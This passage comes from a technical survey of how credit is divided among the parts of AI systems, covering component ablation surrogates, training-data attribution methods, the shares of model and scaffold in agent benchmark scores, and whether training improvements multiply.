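| Both | 60 | 53.75 | 60 |

The surrogate spreads the 25-point interaction evenly, so every prediction is off by a quarter of it, or 6.25 points. It still accounts for 84% of the variance in the scores. The last column starts from the full system's score and subtracts 35 for removing A and 30 for removing B. Those predictions are exact when at most one part is missing but poor when both are. A surrogate is therefore less accurate than this method near the intact system, but more accurate when many parts are missing.

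Shah and colleagues found the same advantage in real networks. In an image classifier with 22,720 components, they ablated a random 5% and predicted the model's margin, the score of the correct category minus the highest score of any other. The surrogate's predictions correlated with the true margins at 0.65, compared with 0.34 for leave-one-out credit. In a smaller classifier with 2,306 components, the surrogate's correlation was 0.74 when they ablated 10%, the same share as in the data used for fitting. It fell to 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%.

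A correlation of 0.74 means that the sum accounts for a little over half of the variation, which is good for an equation with no interactions. But the equation's weights describe how the output responds to ablating a component, which is different from the component being absent. Shah and colleagues point out that setting a component's weights to zero leaves it in place and sends unusual values to the rest of the network.

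The weights were accurate enough to guide edits. Shah and colleagues used them to choose eight of the 22,720 components, and ablating those eight cut the classifier's accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% while leaving its overall accuracy about the same. In another test, they trained a classifier on images that taught it to label any image containing a small blue square as "airplane". The square reduced its accuracy on test images to 37%. Ablating 25 chosen components raised this to 84% and changed accuracy on images without the square by no more than one percentage point.

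Adding terms for interactions can improve a surrogate, but 1,000 components have almost 500,000 pairs. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) narrow the search by assuming that when several parts interact strongly, smaller groups of those parts usually have large effects too. They first tested this on inputs, by hiding words or patches of images. When they removed one part from an important group, the smaller group was also important more than 80% of the time. About 200 terms were enough to describe a model's response to one input, and the surrogates were roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than additive ones. More data kept improving the surrogates with interactions after the additive ones had stopped improving.

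Butler and colleagues then applied the method to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B on a multiple-choice exam. They could remove more heads when they accounted for interactions than when they used an additive surrogate, and interactions between heads in the same layer became more important in deeper layers. Additive credit is thus a reasonable first approximation for components. Its errors are partly systematic, and a manageable number of extra terms can correct them.

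### Predicting an output from the training examples

The same regression can give credit to training data. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. For each test image, they fitted the equation above with zᵢ equal to 1 if training image i was in the half used and 0 otherwise. They also penalized the total size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero, because most training images should have little effect on the output for any one test image.

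The equation uses no information about what the training images show, yet it predicted the classifiers' margins on new random halves of the data with a correlation above 0.99. The correlation is this high partly because the researchers compared each prediction with the average margin of 100 classifiers trained on the same half, which removes most of the randomness of training, and partly because they pooled the results for all test images. Some images are much easier than others whatever the training data, so pooling raises the correlation. The predictions were still good for individual test images.

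Predicting the effect of removing chosen training images is harder than predicting the effect of removing random ones, because the chosen images may be similar to one another. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 images that various methods had picked as relevant to a test image, up to 2.6% of the data. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removal was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a collection of satellite images.

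They then used the equation to find small sets of training images on which a correct answer depended. For about half of the test images, they found a set of at most 250 training images whose removal should cause a misclassification. When they retrained without those images, the classifiers got the test image wrong on average in more than 90% of the cases they tried.

These weights describe an average over many training runs. Two runs on identical data can produce different networks if they start from different random weights or see the data in a different order, so a datamodel cannot say what one particular network owes to an example. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, address this by holding the starting weights and the order of the data fixed. They give every training example a weight of 1, where a weight of 0 would remove it, and calculate how quickly the output f would change if that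 weight changed slightly. This requires working backwards through every step of the training run. The predicted effect of removing a group of examples is then

change in output ≈ −(sum over the removed examples of ∂f/∂wᵢ)

Earlier methods approximated these derivatives, and their predictions were often poor. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of an image classifier's training data and retrained it, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the results, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. This is the strongest evidence that credit for training examples can be additive, because the researchers checked the predictions for particular networks by retraining them.

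The predictions became less accurate as the removed group grew, and the decline was clear once the group reached 20% of the data. Because MAGIC calculates the derivatives exactly, Ilyas and Engstrom attribute the remaining error to curvature, which also limits adding task vectors. The first-order formula has one term for each removed example and leaves out the interactions between examples. Removing 1% of 50,000 images involves 500 examples and about 125,000 pairs, while removing 20% involves 20 times as many examples and 400 times as many pairs.

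Datamodels could predict the effect of leaving out half the data, while MAGIC does poorly with a fifth, because the two methods make their linear approximations in different places. MAGIC's line matches the value and slope of the true curve at the full dataset. A datamodel's line is fitted to results from random halves of the data, so it averages over the interactions typical of such halves. Ilyas and colleagues found that datamodels fitted with other fractions of the data were better at predicting some removals and worse at others. An example's credit therefore depends on how much other data is present, just as the credit for A depends on whether B is present.

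Random removals are also an easy test for additivity to pass, because they rarely take out every example of one kind. Two nearly identical photographs are redundant, so both can have derivatives close to zero, and the formula then predicts almost no effect even from removing both. Butler and colleagues found redundant groups among CIFAR-10 training images, along with groups whose combined effect was greater than the sum of their separate effects. A sum of individual scores may therefore predict the effect of deleting a whole source, such as all the text from one publisher, less reliably than the correlations for random removals suggest.

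For the same reason, these scores do not divide up everything a model can do. Adding them all would amount to predicting the result of training on no data, which is as far as possible from the conditions in which anyone has tested the formula. In the example with A and B, the surrogate predicted a score of 13.75 with neither part, when the actual score was 20, even though it had been fitted to that case. The scores can support an estimate of how much accuracy would fall if certain examples were removed, but not of what percentage of the model's ability those examples produced.

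MAGIC requires the output to change smoothly as the weights on the training examples change, and many standard training procedures do not meet this condition. Starting the analysis a few hundred steps into training often fixes this, but the data used in those earlier steps then gets no credit. The method also needs a separate calculation for each prediction being explained, and each calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

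*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed to explain many predictions. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so one backward pass through training can measure a weighted combination of many predictions at once. The paper's methods choose a small number of informative combinations and use the results to estimate the scores for each prediction. With the same number of passes, these estimates were better than those from the available alternatives for an image classifier and a language model with 92 million weights. Each combination still requires a pass through the whole training run, which is practical for models of that size but would take an extremely large amount of computation for the pre-training of a large language model.

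## How much of an AI agent's score belongs to the model and how much to the scaffold?

An AI agent is a language model running inside a scaffold, the program that supplies its prompts, tools and retries. Credit should be easier to divide between these two parts than among thousands of attention heads, because researchers can swap either part and measure the score again. But public leaderboards contain few such swaps, since most models on them appear in only one scaffold.

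### What a scaffold does

SWE-bench Verified, a common test of coding agents, consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent solves an issue if its change to the code passes a set of hidden tests. A language model only produces text, so the scaffold gives it the issue, lets it open files and run commands, returns the results and controls when the run ends. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the scaffold's work into six jobs: presenting observations, managing the model's limited context, running the loop of steps, carrying out actions, storing files and progress, and checking the results.

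A scaffold's design affects the score. If a command fails, one scaffold might return the error message and let the model try again, while another ends the attempt. A leaderboard score therefore belongs to the combination of a particular model and a particular scaffold. Neither usually achieves anything alone, so there is no fact about what percentage of the solved issues the model produced. Researchers can only measure how the score changes when they swap in a different model or scaffold.

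A scaffold can do so much of a task that differences between models no longer affect the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark in which agents download trade records from an unreliable source and submit a clean copy. The original scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the records itself. In one test with this scaffold, all seven models' submissions were identical and correct. When the models had to do those steps themselves, four still had perfect scores, one scored 0.4 out of 1, and two scored zero.

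### The case that scaffolds matter most

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that on long tasks, and among models of similar ability, the scaffold often affects the score more than the model does. They cite results on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a scaffold for software engineering, and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12% in the same two scaffolds. They also cite results on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test, where six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard scaffold, but moving Claude Opus 4.5 from that scaffold to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points.

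Different teams built these scaffolds with different budgets, so such comparisons cannot show which features made the difference. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested three models with three scaffolds of their own on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold kept the whole history of the attempt and never retried a failed tool call. The improved one compressed the history, simplified the tool descriptions and retried failed calls. The full one also checked the model's work at each step and could return to an earlier state. The table gives the average score over two runs.

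| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5. The variance across scaffolds was on average 7.8 times the variance across models. About 88% of the total variance in the nine scores is associated with the scaffold, 3% with the model and 9% with the interaction between the two.

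The experiment shows that the scaffold can affect an agent's score more than the model does, but the choice of models and scaffolds made this result likely. The researchers picked three models that scored within one point of each other on a coding leaderboard, and designed scaffolds that ranged from bare to elaborate. They do not claim that the ratio of 7.8 is universal.

The evidence for an interaction between model and scaffold is also weaker than it first appears. Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared each pair of models across each pair of scaffolds, and in six of the nine comparisons, switching scaffolds changed which model scored higher. Three of those six reversals depend on a gap of half a point, which is one attempt in 200. Every model did best in the full scaffold and worst in the minimal one, so the order of the scaffolds never changed.

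### Additive abilities or reversals?

Two groups studied public leaderboards and reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether models and scaffolds interact. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. They gave every model and every scaffold its own ability and assumed that the two add:

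log-odds of success = model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty

For example, if a model's ability is 1.2, its scaffold's ability is 0.3 and a task's difficulty is 0.5, the log-odds of success are 1.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.0, or a 73% chance.

Ge and colleagues tested the formula on pairs left out of the data used to fit it, though that data included each model and each scaffold in other pairs. They measured how often the formula predicted a higher chance of success for a randomly chosen success than for a randomly chosen failure. On SWE-bench Verified the result was 0.930, close to the 0.949 from a statistical model fitted to all the data, so they concluded that the abilities add without pairwise interactions. But this is a lenient test of additivity, because much of the accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard. Predictions that used only each task's average success rate scored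 0.852. Ge and colleagues also warn that the abilities may stop being independent as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, found clear signs of interaction between models and scaffolds in SWE-bench Verified submissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 issues across nine scaffolds, a range of 29.8 percentage points. Where two models had both run in the same two scaffolds, they calculated the interaction from the four scores. Six of the nine interactions were statistically significant. In one case, the Agentless scaffold beat one from the company EPAM when both used GPT-4o but lost to it when both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an interaction of 15.1 points.

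The same study offers only weak evidence for additivity. A sum of scaffold and model effects accounted for 98.9% of the variance in the scores of 20 scaffold-model pairs, but those pairs involved ten scaffolds and seven models, so the sum had 16 adjustable constants to fit 20 scores. It would fit well even if the interactions were substantial.

### Splitting the variance into model, scaffold and pair

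Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, put both views into one statistical model by adding a term for the particular pair:

log-odds of success = μ(model) + γ(scaffold) + δ(pair) − b(task)

Here b is the difficulty of the task. If δ is always zero, this is the formula that Ge and colleagues used, so the test for additivity is whether δ must vary to fit the data. The statistical model treats the μ, γ and δ values as random draws from three bell curves and estimates the width of each. The variance of each curve, divided by the sum of the three variances, is the share of the differences in ability associated with the AI model, the scaffold or the pair, respectively.

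Bulut fitted this to 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, which contain 83,000 results on individual tasks. Across all the runs, 53% of the variance in ability was associated with the model, 38% with the scaffold and 9% with the particular combination of the two.

The split between model and scaffold is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds ran only one model. If a company submits its own model in its own scaffold, and neither appears anywhere else, a strong model in a weak scaffold would explain the score exactly as well as a weak model in a strong scaffold. Statisticians call the two effects confounded. The calculation still produces a split, but for such runs it depends mostly on the assumed bell curves.

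To avoid this, Bulut kept removing runs whose model appeared in only one scaffold or whose scaffold had only one model, until none remained. This left a connected core of 35 runs, with ten models and ten scaffolds. Bulut then repeated the whole analysis on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks done in a terminal. Its leaderboard has many more overlapping pairs and calls for five attempts at each task.

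| Runs included | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 109 runs with one disclosed model | 68% | 24% | 7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, connected core of 35 runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, connected core of 98 runs | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The model's share rises as the confounding falls. The SWE-bench core figures are rough, with 95% intervals of 54% to 93% for the model and 2% to 39% for the scaffold. The Terminal-Bench intervals are much narrower, at 82% to 93% for the model and 4% to 14% for the scaffold over all runs. Bulut also found support for the Terminal-Bench figures by estimating the models' effects without runs in Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference scaffold, and comparing them with the same models' abilities in Terminus 2. The correlation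 was 0.95 across the 25 models with both measures, so a model that does well in other scaffolds usually does well in Terminus 2.

### What the pair term contains

Removing the term for each model-scaffold pair made the fit much worse on both benchmarks, so the scores are not strictly a sum of separate model and scaffold effects. This does not prove that models and scaffolds interact, because, as Bulut points out, the pair term also absorbs variation between runs and differences the labels don't record, such as a newer version of the scaffold or a larger number of attempts. Repeated submissions with the same labels differed by more than measurement error could explain.

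Such differences could account for much of the reversal involving EPAM's scaffold. In Bulut's data, that scaffold solved 26% of the issues with GPT-4o, about 12 points fewer than Agentless. Given an interaction of 15.1 points, EPAM's lead with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only about three points. But EPAM's figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an average of three submissions, which solved 198, 277 and 314 issues (40%, 55% and 63%) according to Liu and colleagues. If we used only the lowest of the three, Agentless would lead by roughly ten points with Claude too, and the interaction would almost disappear. Liu and colleagues' tests allowed for chance in the selection of tasks but not for variation between runs, so they could not rule out this explanation.

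Errors in the data can also look like interactions. Bulut dropped two runs whose task files contradicted their reported scores. One file marked every task as unsolved, although the run had reported a score of 69.6%. Including those two runs raised the variance of the pair term from 0.29 to 1.67.

A share of 5% can still matter for a particular pair. In the SWE-bench core, the pair effects had a standard deviation of 0.56 on the log-odds scale. If an agent would otherwise solve a task half the time, an effect of that size changes its chance of success to 64% or 36%. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one pair in 20 has an effect at least twice as large, which would change the chance to at least 75% or at most 25%. The share is small because the differences between the models in the sample were far larger than the pair effects.

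### Predicting pairs that nobody has run

A more practical test of additivity is whether separate results for a model and a scaffold can predict their score together. Bulut set aside some of the SWE-bench runs, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing scores. In 36 cases, the model and the scaffold each appeared in other runs, but never together. Bulut compared the formula with a simpler rule that adds the model's and the scaffold's average scores, in percentage points, and subtracts the average of all the runs.

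| Method | Average error, SWE-bench Verified | Average error, Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all runs | 19.3 points | 18.4 points |
| Adding raw scores | 13.7 points | 12.1 points |
| Adding on the log-odds scale | 7.4 points | 4.1 points |
| Average of the same model's other runs | 7.2 points | 4.9 points |

Adding model and scaffold effects in log-odds instead of percentage points roughly halved the prediction error on SWE-bench and cut it by two thirds on Terminal-Bench. One reason is that adding percentage points can predict scores above 100%, while adding log-odds cannot. Models and scaffolds that seem to interact strongly in percentage points can therefore be close to additive in log-odds.

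However, the comparison exaggerates the importance of the choice of scale, because adding raw averages also counts some of the model's strength twice. Suppose the average run scores 50%, a strong model averages 70%, and a scaffold used only with strong models also averages 70%. The rule predicts 90% for the two together, even if the scaffold contributes nothing. The log-odds formula avoids most of this error because it estimates the effects of models and scaffolds jointly. When only the model or only the scaffold had appeared in other SWE-bench runs, the rule had just one average to use, and its error was 9.6 points, compared with 11.2 for the log-odds formula. A fair test of scale alone would estimate the effects jointly in both percentage points and log-odds.

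The bottom row of the table also limits what the test shows about scaffolds. On SWE-bench, the average of the same model's other runs predicted the missing score as well as the full formula, so knowing the scaffold did not improve the prediction. On Terminal-Bench, it reduced the error by less than one point. A formula can therefore predict new pairs well mainly because the scaffolds in the sample made little difference.

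### Comparisons designed in advance

Leaderboards record whatever teams choose to submit. Two research groups instead decided in advance which models to run in which scaffolds.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, with three attempts at each. Every model ran in Terminus-2 and in its developer's scaffold (Codex for OpenAI's models, Claude Code for Anthropic's and Gemini CLI for Google's). After allowing for the difficulty of each benchmark, the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffold. A large gap between the models was likely, because they ranged from the very small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6.

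The researchers also selected 82 of the hardest sound tasks, called Harbor-Index, and tested nine models on them. The three strongest models scored higher in their developers' own scaffolds than in Terminus-2. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 28.0% in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.7% in Claude Code and 15.9% in Terminus-2. The other six models ran in Claude Code, which was not built for them, and three of them did slightly worse there than in Terminus-2. Kimi K2.6 scored 6.1% instead of 8.5%. This suggests that scaffolds work best with the models their developers had in mind, but the evidence is weak. Kimi's two scores differ by only two tasks, and each pairing of model and scaffold attempted each task only once. Nobody ran GPT-5.5 in Claude Code, so it is unclear whether Codex suits OpenAI's models or is simply a better scaffold than Terminus-2.

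In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran every combination of five open models and five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for a total of 8,025 attempts. The repeated runs let them separate the interaction between model and scaffold from chance variation, which Bulut could not do. On average over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction for 12% and variation between runs for 18%.

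The averages hide large differences between kinds of task. When agents had to find facts in long patient histories, the scaffold and its interaction with the model together accounted for 40% of the variance. On multi-step work with clinical data, where agents rarely succeeded, 40% of the variance was between runs.

Individual pairs could differ even more. On tasks that involved using hospital websites, the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B succeeded 42% of the time in Codex and 47% in Claude Code. GPT-OSS-120B never succeeded in Codex and succeeded 26% of the time in Claude Code. The interaction is 21 points, the difference between GPT-OSS's 26-point gain from switching to Claude Code and Qwen's 5-point gain. OpenAI makes both Codex and GPT-OSS, so this result is evidence against the idea that a developer's scaffold suits its own models.

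Wang and colleagues also found that, on the calculation and patient-history tasks, the scaffolds differed mostly in how often the agent gave any answer before it stopped or ran out of time. The proportion of attempts with an answer varied between scaffolds by up to 54 points. On questions that the agents answered in every scaffold, scores usually varied by only two to six points. In these tests, then, the scaffold affected whether the model finished much more than whether a finished answer was correct.

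### Why the studies disagree

The shares of variance in these studies depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers sampled, and they are not shares of causation. Two of the experiments got nearly opposite results. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested three models with three scaffolds. The gap between the best and worst scaffold, averaged over models, was 10.0 points, and the gap between the best and worst model, averaged over scaffolds, was 1.8 points. Their scaffold gap was about 5.5 times the model gap, while Shi and colleagues found a model gap 5.2 times the scaffold gap. Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose similar models and very different scaffolds, while Shi and colleagues chose very different models and four scaffolds that people already used.

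Bulut's estimates show how much this choice can matter. In the SWE-bench core, the variances were 5.11 for models, 0.85 for scaffolds and 0.31 for pairs. If the scaffolds and pair effects stayed the same but the models were so similar that their variance was only 0.1, the model's share would fall from 81% to 8%. The scaffold's share would rise to 67% and the pair's to 25%, even though no scaffold had improved.

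Wang and colleagues saw this kind of change in their own data. On the patient-history tasks, the variance across scaffolds was 0.64 times the variance across models when they included all five models, and 1.45 times when they included only three of them, with the same tasks and scaffolds.

The range of models compared also explains most of the conflict between Bulut and the claim that scaffolds matter more than models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues wrote that their thesis would be in tension with studies of this kind if those consistently found less variance among scaffolds than among models, and Bulut found less on both leaderboards. But the thesis covers only models of comparable ability, and the SWE-bench runs date from October 2023 to September 2026, when models improved greatly. The model matters most to someone choosing among all of those models, but the scaffold could easily matter more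 to someone choosing among the three best models of a given month.

The dispute over additivity has a similar explanation. Ge and colleagues tested how well a sum predicts results overall, and it does so well because the typical pair effect is small compared with the differences between models. Liu and colleagues tested whether particular sets of four scores depart from a sum, and some do. Both findings can hold in the same data. An additive formula can estimate roughly where an untested pair will rank, but it can't rule out that a particular model will fail in a particular scaffold, as GPT-OSS-120B did in Codex.

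### How to separate the parts

To identify an interaction, researchers must run at least two models in each of two scaffolds, on the same tasks and with the same limits on time and steps. They must repeat the runs for each pair to distinguish an interaction from chance. They must also record the exact version of the scaffold, or an update between runs will look like an interaction. In the earlier example, the interaction calculated from four scores had a standard error of more than nine points with 100 tasks, and the error would still be about four points with 500.

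Ge and colleagues put the cost of one run of SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500, so running each of 20 models once in each of ten scaffolds would cost $70,000 to $100,000. Bulut suggests running every new model in a fixed reference scaffold and a few strong models in every new scaffold. With two strong models, this takes 38 runs instead of 200 and costs $13,000 to $19,000. This design connects all the models and scaffolds, so their separate effects are no longer confounded. But it measures interactions only for the two models that ran in every scaffold. For the other 162 pairs, a team has to assume that the model and scaffold effects add, or test the pairs it intends to use.

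Comparing whole scaffolds also cannot show which feature caused a difference in score. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) proposes comparing agents that have the same model and tools but different control loops, or the same loop but different ways of compressing the history. Wang and colleagues similarly built a scaffold in which they could switch off one feature at a time. Without automatic summaries of earlier steps, both models they tested failed almost all the hospital-website tasks, because the history outgrew the space available. The value of the planning tool depended almost entirely on the model. Removing it left Qwen's success rate at 44% but reduced GPT-OSS-120B's from 18% to about zero. GPT-OSS also gave up much sooner without it, after a median of 63 turns instead of 176.

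## Do improvements to training multiply?

Developers of language models collect many improvements to training, such as cleaner data, a new activation function or a better optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). They usually measure each improvement by its compute multiplier and often assume that these can be multiplied together, so that improvements worth 2× and 3× cut the computation sixfold. The assumption fails if the improvements interact. It can also fail if a multiplier measured in a small training run doesn't hold in a large one.

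### The multiplier as a function of scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define the compute multiplier as a function, f(C), instead of a single number. If the old method reaches some level of performance with C operations, the new method reaches it with C/f(C). An improvement is scale-invariant if f(C) is the same at every C. A scale-dependent improvement might have a multiplier of 2 in a small run and 20 in a large one.

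Suppose the old method needs 1,000 units of computation, and improvement A has a multiplier of 2 at that scale. With A, the developer needs 500 units. If the developer then adds improvement B, the multiplier that matters is B's multiplier in a 500-unit run that already uses A:

joint multiplier at C = f_A(C) × f_B(C/f_A(C), with A in place)

Published multipliers usually come from tests of B without A. Multiplying them assumes that B helps equally with and without A, and equally at 500 and 1,000 units. If A's multiplier is 2, and B's is 3 at 1,000 units but only 2.5 at 500, the joint multiplier is 5 instead of 6, even if A doesn't change B's multiplier at either scale.

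### Removing parts and adding parts

Gundlach and colleagues tested the multiplication rule on a Transformer with 3.6 million weights, trained on web text. They changed one component at a time, tried several learning rates for each version, and compared the computation needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Activation function: GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17× |
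| Encoding of word positions: sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44× |
| Normalisation (RMSNorm): after each block to before it | 1.87× |
| Type of normalisation: LayerNorm to RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× |
| Optimizer: SGD to AdamW | 1.67× |

They then built an older-style "Retro" Transformer by reversing four choices at once: the activation function, the normalisation, the position encoding and the learning-rate schedule. If the separate gains had multiplied, the modern version would have been 3.55 times as efficient as this one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient.

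They made the same comparison with an LSTM, the recurrent design common in language models before the Transformer appeared in 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a joint gain of 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. The prediction includes the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer as a single gain of about 6×, so nearly all of the error again comes from the four components above.

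The size of the shortfall depends heavily on how Gundlach and colleagues measured the joint gain. The 1.33× figure comes from curves fitted to runs of at least 10¹⁶ operations, but a Transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 with only about 10¹⁵, so they had to extend both curves downwards. In a footnote, they report that individual training runs gave 2.7× instead. The separate gains also came from individual runs, so 2.7× against 3.55× is probably the fairer comparison, and it still shows an interaction, though a much smaller one.

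In Gundlach and colleagues' explanation, the improvements depend on each other, although calling the gains sub-multiplicative, as they do, makes it sound as if the improvements overlap. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because it doesn't fit the other parts. Similarly, reversing one component of a modern Transformer may do more damage than its share of the whole would suggest.

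Suppose a model needs 120 units of computation with neither of two improvements, 100 with either one alone, and 40 with both. Adding either to the old system gives a multiplier of 1.2, and the product of the two multipliers is 1.44. Removing either from the new system raises the computation needed from 40 to 100 units, a multiplier of 2.5, and the product is 6.25. The true joint multiplier is 3. Each improvement works better with the other, so multiplying the gains measured by removal overstates the joint gain, and multiplying those measured by addition understates it, as with the two causes of lung cancer. If the improvements overlapped, the errors would be reversed. A product that is too large therefore suggests complementary parts if the researchers removed them, and overlapping parts if they added them.

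In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) added parts to a bare baseline. They trained small GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million weights.

| Added to the baseline | 50 million weights | 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.836× | 1.421× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.870× | 1.350× |
| FlashAttention | 1.063× | 1.000× |
| Product of the three | 3.65× | 1.92× |
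| All three together, measured | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The product was too large by only 5% to 7%, which could be due to a slight overlap or to noise. FlashAttention speeds up training by moving data around the chip more efficiently, without changing what the model calculates, so its multiplier in operations should be exactly 1. Its measured multiplier was 1.063×, which suggests that errors of about 6% are normal in this experiment.

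Some changes seem to overlap. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 variants of a model with 1.2 billion weights and averaged each one's scores on 12 benchmarks. QK-Norm, which rescales the lists of numbers that attention compares, raised the average by 0.53 percentage points. Selective Attention, which lets the model pay less attention to distracting words, raised it by 0.45. Using both raised it by 0.23, less than either did alone. The interaction (the combined gain minus the sum of the separate gains) is −0.75 points, with a standard error of about 0.4, judging by how much the baseline's score varied between random seeds.

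In a model with 3 billion weights, QK-Norm alone gained 1.4 points, Selective Attention alone gained 1.1, and the two together gained 1.2. But all three gains are measured against a single baseline run. If that run scored low by chance, both separate gains are inflated and the changes seem to overlap more than they do. All seven promising variants beat the baseline by at least 0.9 points, which is a reason to suspect it was low.

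There is no good evidence here for applying a standard discount to the product of several multipliers. The size and even the sign of the interaction depend on which parts are combined.

### Gains that grow with compute

To see whether multipliers change with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best loss that each design achieved with a given amount of computation:

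loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α describes how quickly the rest of the loss falls as computation increases. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

Setting the two models' losses equal and solving for the ratio of their computation shows that the Transformer's multiplier is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's computation. Each tenfold increase in C therefore raises the multiplier by a factor of about 1.9. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4. An LSTM needs roughly a hundred times as much computation to reach the second loss as the first, so the formula gives about a 3.6-fold increase in the multiplier, which matches the measurements.

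The Retro Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the exponent with the four newer components, so those components improved efficiency by a nearly constant factor. The team treats this factor as scale-invariant, which is reasonable over the range they tested. But even the small difference in exponents would raise the factor by about 80% over a millionfold increase in computation.

An improvement can also be scale-dependent without changing the exponent. A developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a larger model and more training data. Kaplan scaling, an influential recommendation from 2020, uses most of any extra computation for larger models. Chinchilla scaling, from 2022, increases model size and data in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much extra computation Kaplan scaling requires if Chinchilla scaling is correct. The two recommendations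 are close at moderate scales, where Kaplan scaling was developed, and diverge in larger runs. At about 10²² operations, switching to Chinchilla scaling reduces the computation needed by a factor of 3.7.

They extended all these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and estimated a total gain over the LSTM of 3,360×. Replacing the LSTM with a Transformer that followed Kaplan scaling contributed 352×, and changing to Chinchilla scaling contributed 3.7×. These two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a log scale. Most of the rest comes from newer components (1.33×) and mixtures of experts (2×, an estimate from other studies).

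These totals are very uncertain. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the estimate extends the curves to roughly 100,000 times the computation of the largest run. If the gap between the two exponents varies by 25% in either direction while the curves still pass through the measured losses at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranges from 485× to 35,860×. Using 1.33× rather than 2.7× for the newer components also halves the total. The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is much stronger than the evidence for any particular figure at 10²² operations.

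Sanderson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in smaller changes. Multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing some of the attention calculations, had a multiplier of 0.67 in their smaller model and 0.93 in the larger one, so it did less harm as the model grew. The multiplier for sparse attention, in which each word attends to only some of the earlier ones, rose from 0.52 to 0.96. The 0.96 is doubtful because the larger model's final loss with sparse attention was clearly lower than the baseline's, which should have produced a multiplier above 1.

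The study classifies layer normalisation and rotary encoding as compute-independent, but the table above shows that their multipliers fell sharply in the larger model, and the joint gain fell from 3.48× to 1.80×. With only two model sizes and a fixed number of training steps, the experiment cannot show whether these gains level off or disappear.

Josephson (2025), who worked on the study, concludes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that if the largest improvements show little benefit in small runs, researchers need a lot of computation to discover them, not only to use them. Josephson also reports a reply from the AI researcher Tom Davidson that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller experiments. The LSTM results partly support both views. Two curves fitted to tiny models were enough to reveal the Transformer's growing advantage, but a comparison at one size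 would have missed it.

### The choice of reference

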